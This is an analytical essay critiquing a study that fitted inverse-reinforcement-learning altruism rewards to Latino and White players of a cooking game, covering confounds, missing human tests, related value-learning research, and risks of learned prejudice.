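A reward fitted to a group's play could support three claims. The weakest is that an agent trained on it shares about as much as the group did, on average, in the same game. A stronger one is that the reward predicts how the group would behave in other situations. The strongest is that the reward represents something the group values. In their abstract, Oliveira and colleagues mostly refer to the group's average behaviour. The University of Washington's summary goes further, saying that the agents "learned the altruistic values of the group they were trained on".

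To support the weakest claim, a researcher has to count the agent's gifts and compare them with those of players left out of the fit. The published sharing ratios put the two groups in the expected order, but they aren't counts. To test predictions about other situations, a researcher has to observe people from both groups in those situations, which the Washington study didn't do. The claim about values needs construct validity, the psychologists' term for whether a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure. A measure of generosity should agree with other measures of the same person's generosity, and it shouldn't depend much on, say, practice at video games. The study reports no other measure of generosity and no measure of gaming experience.

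### Other reasons the groups might have differed

Women made up 77.9% of the White participants and 51.8% of the Latino participants. This imbalance matters because men shared more than women in round 1. In the supplement to the 2023 version, Oliveira and colleagues describe this gender effect as twice the size of the difference between the ethnic groups.

The share of men was 26 percentage points higher in the Latino group. If men gave away 0.20 more onions per soup than women, that difference alone would produce a gap of 0.26 × 0.20 ≈ 0.05 onions per soup between the ethnic groups, about half of the 0.10 the study found. But the supplement also describes men as "about 10% more" altruistic. If that means 0.10 more onions per soup, gender would explain about a quarter of the gap, and if it means 10% more than women's average, gender would explain almost none of it.

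After controlling for gender, age and political orientation, the researchers still found that Latino participants shared significantly more. That is reasonable evidence about the players but not about the fitted rewards, because the researchers sorted the traces by ethnicity alone and report no adjustment for gender before fitting. The 0.27 and 0.08 that the study assigns to the partner's onion may therefore partly reflect how many men were in each group. A simple correction would have been to give the White men's traces extra weight, so that men counted equally in both groups.

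Ethnicity is also a weak predictor of how much any one player shares. The F statistic for round 1 implies that ethnicity explains about 4% of the variance in sharing, and the 2023 model that added gender, age and politics explained only 8%.

Players' beliefs about their partner are harder to correct for, because Oliveira and colleagues didn't measure them. Suppose cooking an onion is worth 2 to everyone and helping a real person is worth 1. Players who are 90% sure their partner is a person value a gift at 0.9 and give away 25% of their onions, while players who are 50% sure value it at 0.5 and give away 18%. An algorithm that ignores beliefs would wrongly assign the first group a higher reward for helping. Asking players "Did you think the other chef was a person?" after the last round would have helped rule this out.

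People's choices can also depend on what they expect others to do. In *Cooperation in Context*, Gerkey (2013) ran a public goods game in Kamchatka, Russia, where fishing and herding collectives survive from Soviet times. Players decided how much to pay into a common fund that benefits everyone. When Gerkey described the game in terms of the collectives, the relationship between players' contributions and their expectations of others changed. A reward fitted only to the contributions couldn't distinguish a change in expectations from a change in how much people cared about the group.

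Paying everyone the same amount, whatever they scored, may also have widened the gap between the groups, as Oliveira and colleagues suggest.

### One culture, two descriptions of a game

Oliveira and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which people from the same culture gave at two different levels. In *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game*, Cronk (2007) studied the Maasai idea of *osotua*, a gift-giving relationship based on obligation, need, respect and restraint. In the trust game, the first player receives money and may pass any part of it to the second. The experimenter multiplies that amount, and the second player may then return any amount.

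Cronk had Maasai men in north central Kenya play fifty of these games. Half began with no deliberate framing and half with the statement "This is an osotua game". In the framed games, both players gave less money and the first player expected less back. Larger gifts also tended to bring smaller returns.

An IRL algorithm fitted to the framed games would probably give the partner's money a lower weight than one fitted to the unframed games. Someone who saw only the two rewards might conclude that the unframed games came from a more generous culture. But the lower weight may not mean less concern for the partner. Restraint is part of *osotua*, so a man who passes on little could be taking the relationship more seriously. The amount of money alone doesn't distinguish restraint from indifference.

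How much people share also depends on what they are sharing. Archambault, Kalenscher and De Laat (2019) had Maasai participants divide either money or one of six other resources with people at varying social distances, and both the resource and the distance affected how much they shared. It is therefore risky to assume, as in the Washington donation task, that the value people place on a partner's onion can stand in for the value they place on a partner's money.

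### The missing human test

No participants played the donation task, so there are no human results to compare with those of the Latino-trained and White-trained agents. Oliveira and colleagues propose making this comparison, and accept that a mismatch would imply the AI is "culturally misaligned".

The study would be fairly cheap. If the groups differed by as much as they did in the kitchen (0.40 standard deviations), about 130 people from each group would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At 2 dollars each, the original rate, their pay would total a little over 500 dollars.

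Finding that Latino participants donate more would still be weak support for IRL, because anyone who had seen the round 1 averages could have guessed it. The fitted rewards predict more specifically that both agents should donate freely while their own supply is safe, and differ mainly when money is scarce enough to make a donation risky. If people's donations followed that pattern, the rewards would have predicted something that the averages don't. Another useful check is whether the individuals who gave away the most onions donated the most money.

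The argument for using IRL here depends heavily on this kind of evidence. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary supervised learning could also produce an agent with each group's average behaviour. They claim that a reward has the advantage of extending to new situations. The study shows that a reward can be reused in new situations, but it doesn't show that people would behave the same way, because no people played in them.

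### An average that leaves people out

Even an accurate group average may describe few of the group's members. If sharing followed a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen Latino player would have shared more than a randomly chosen White player about 61% of the time. An assistant that adjusted its generosity to a user's ethnicity would often adjust it in the wrong direction.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) shows that an average can hide differences between groups of people. It uses data from 388 Swiss rail travellers, each of whom chose between two routes nine times. The method scores every route on time, cost and comfort, and gives each group of travellers its own weights for those three values.

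With one set of weights for everybody, the model agreed with 80.7% of each traveller's choices on average. Nearly all the weight was on comfort. With three groups, agreement rose to 84.5%:

| Travellers in group | Main value and its weight | On business trips | On shopping trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 262 | Comfort, 0.92 | 6% | 9% |
| 88 | Time, 0.70 | 23% | 3% |
| 38 | Cost, 0.89 | 3% | 16% |

Agreement improves only slightly, but the weights change considerably. About a third of the travellers chose mainly by time or cost, both of which had almost no weight in the single set. The match with trip purpose is encouraging because the algorithm was not given that information, and business travellers plausibly want to save time and shoppers to save money.

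The comfort weight itself may not measure how much travellers value comfort. In 28% of the comparisons, one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains, so the researchers let the fitting process determine which counted as more comfortable. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that the model exploited this freedom. In those cases, it may simply have rated whichever route the travellers chose as more comfortable.

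*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the grouping approach from single choices to sequences of actions, but tests it in artificial environments.

### Perfect imitation with the wrong values

In a simulation, researchers know the agents' true values, so they can directly test whether a program that imitates the agents well has also inferred their values correctly. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulated drivers on part of Shanghai's road network. Each driver put some weight on sustainability (using little fuel), comfort and efficiency (arriving quickly). Their program first learned from comparisons between routes what each value meant, then used IRL to infer the drivers' weights.

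One driver had weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, where the first is for sustainability. The algorithm inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, giving sustainability a substantial weight although the driver didn't care about it. The fitted policy still chose the same routes as the driver from every starting point, apart from ties, and the inferred weights ranked random pairs of routes correctly 95% of the time. Faster roads also use less fuel in this network, so the algorithm could move weight from efficiency to sustainability without changing any route.

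In a second simulation, firefighters balanced professionalism against proximity, meaning closeness to the people they serve. The algorithm recovered every weight to within about 0.002. The two values conflicted more often than the drivers' values did. The firefighters also acted with some randomness, whereas the drivers always took their best route, and that randomness gives evidence of how strongly the firefighters preferred one action to another.

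Such results suggest recording people in situations where their possible motives conflict. In the Washington kitchen, the bridge is closer than the pot, so a player who wants to help the partner and a player who wants to save steps would choose the same action. Recording players in the altered layouts where the bridge is farther away would have separated these motives better than recording more rounds in the original layout.

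Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also assume that everyone in a society agrees on what each value means, and warn that this may fail in multicultural societies. This is a serious problem for comparing cultures. If one group sees giving a partner an unrequested onion as kind and another sees it as condescending, a person who respects their partner will act differently in each group. A single "other agent has onion" feature can't represent that disagreement.

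### Comparing inferred motives with human judgement

Cognitive scientists have used similar models for a different purpose, to explain how people work out each other's goals. They can check these models by asking people what they think someone's goal is.

In *Help or Hinder* (2009), Ullman, Baker and colleagues showed 20 adults short animations of a large and a small figure in a maze containing a flower and a tree. The large figure could push the small one and, in half of the 24 scenarios, move a boulder. At four points in each scenario, 96 in all, viewers judged whether the large figure wanted to reach the flower, reach the tree, help the small figure or hinder it.

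The model assumes that the large figure's reward in each state is

ρ × (the small figure's expected reward) − (the cost of the large figure's action)

A positive ρ means helping and a negative one means hindering, much like the altruism level λ. The model works out which goal best explains the movements, allowing for some mistakes. Ullman and colleagues compared it with a model that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the figures. Correlations with the viewers' judgements were:

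| Judgement | Model of goals | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| All goals | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The cue model did slightly better on the flower and the tree, but it often failed to distinguish helping from hindering. It also transferred badly, as its correlation with people's judgments fell to 0.42 when the researchers fitted it to scenarios without a moving boulder and tested it on scenarios with one.

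In one scenario where viewers and the model disagreed, the large figure pushed the small one a single step towards the flower and then left for the tree. Viewers saw this as help, but the model didn't classify it that way because the small figure was almost at the flower anyway and the large one could have saved its effort. People seem to give credit for help even when it makes little difference, and a reward based only on the partner's result would not capture this.

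In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) tested how people interpret a choice in light of its alternatives. They asked 85 students to rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item, X. The items were sweets for some students and electric shocks for others, where "liking" a shock meant tolerating it. Taking X alone over four other single sweets is strong evidence that the chooser likes X. Taking a bag with X and three other sweets over a bag with one sweet is weak evidence, since almost anyone would do it.

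The model uses Bayes' rule:

P(preferences | choice) = P(choice | preferences) × P(preferences) / P(choice)

The denominator is the probability of the choice averaged over the preferences the person might have, so a choice that was likely anyway is weak evidence of what they prefer. The model's rankings correlated with the students' at 0.98 for sweets and at 0.90 or 0.93 for shocks, depending on how the model compared preferences. When Jern and colleagues used only the probability that someone who liked X most would make the choice, the correlation for sweets was −0.51.

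The same reasoning applies to a gift of an onion. Suppose a caring player gives away 50% of their onions when the bridge is close, and an indifferent player gives away 40% to save steps. The caring player is then only 1.25 times as likely to give an onion away. If the bridge is far away, and the caring player gives away 30% while the indifferent player gives away 5%, the caring player is six times as likely to do so.

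Neither study shows that the model found anyone's true motive. The researchers invented the animations and the choices, so the correlations show only that the model's inferences resemble those of observers, who can be wrong. The Washington team could still use the method by showing people clips from the kitchen, asking how much each chef cares about the partner, and checking whether the fitted rewards predict those ratings better than a simple count of gifts does. As a separate check, it could ask the players themselves.

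### Readable values, prejudice and imitation

It is still worth trying to infer values from behaviour, because people often find it hard to state the principles they follow and may describe themselves as kinder than they are. Andrew Meltzoff, a psychologist on the Washington team, told the University of Washington that the values children learn are "more 'caught' than 'taught'". A reward over named features also lets an administrator check what an agent has learned, periodically or after a complaint. Oliveira and colleagues argue that this would make problems easier to fix than in a large network without such features.

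An agent that learns from a community can learn the community's prejudices. Oliveira and colleagues cite evidence that children pick up racial biases by watching adults. If players in a kitchen shared less with partners of a certain ethnicity, a more accurate fit would produce a more prejudiced agent. This prejudice might not be visible in the reward if its features left out ethnicity but included something correlated with it, such as the partner's name.

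Oliveira and colleagues suggest filters that monitor what the agent learns from and what it does, to block discriminatory or illegal behaviour. Such filters seem necessary, but they would have to compare many actions across partners, because an agent that gives onions to 27% of one group and 12% of another may never take an action that looks wrong by itself. Somebody also has to decide which differences are unacceptable, so the designers have to state some principles explicitly.

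The researchers also warn that someone could use the method to make an agent imitate a person's culture and gain that person's trust, and could do this to many people at once. They call for research into when cultural imitation becomes harmful and for safeguards against abuse, but don't propose a specific safeguard. The filters would offer little protection against this misuse, because anyone building a deceptive agent could leave them out.
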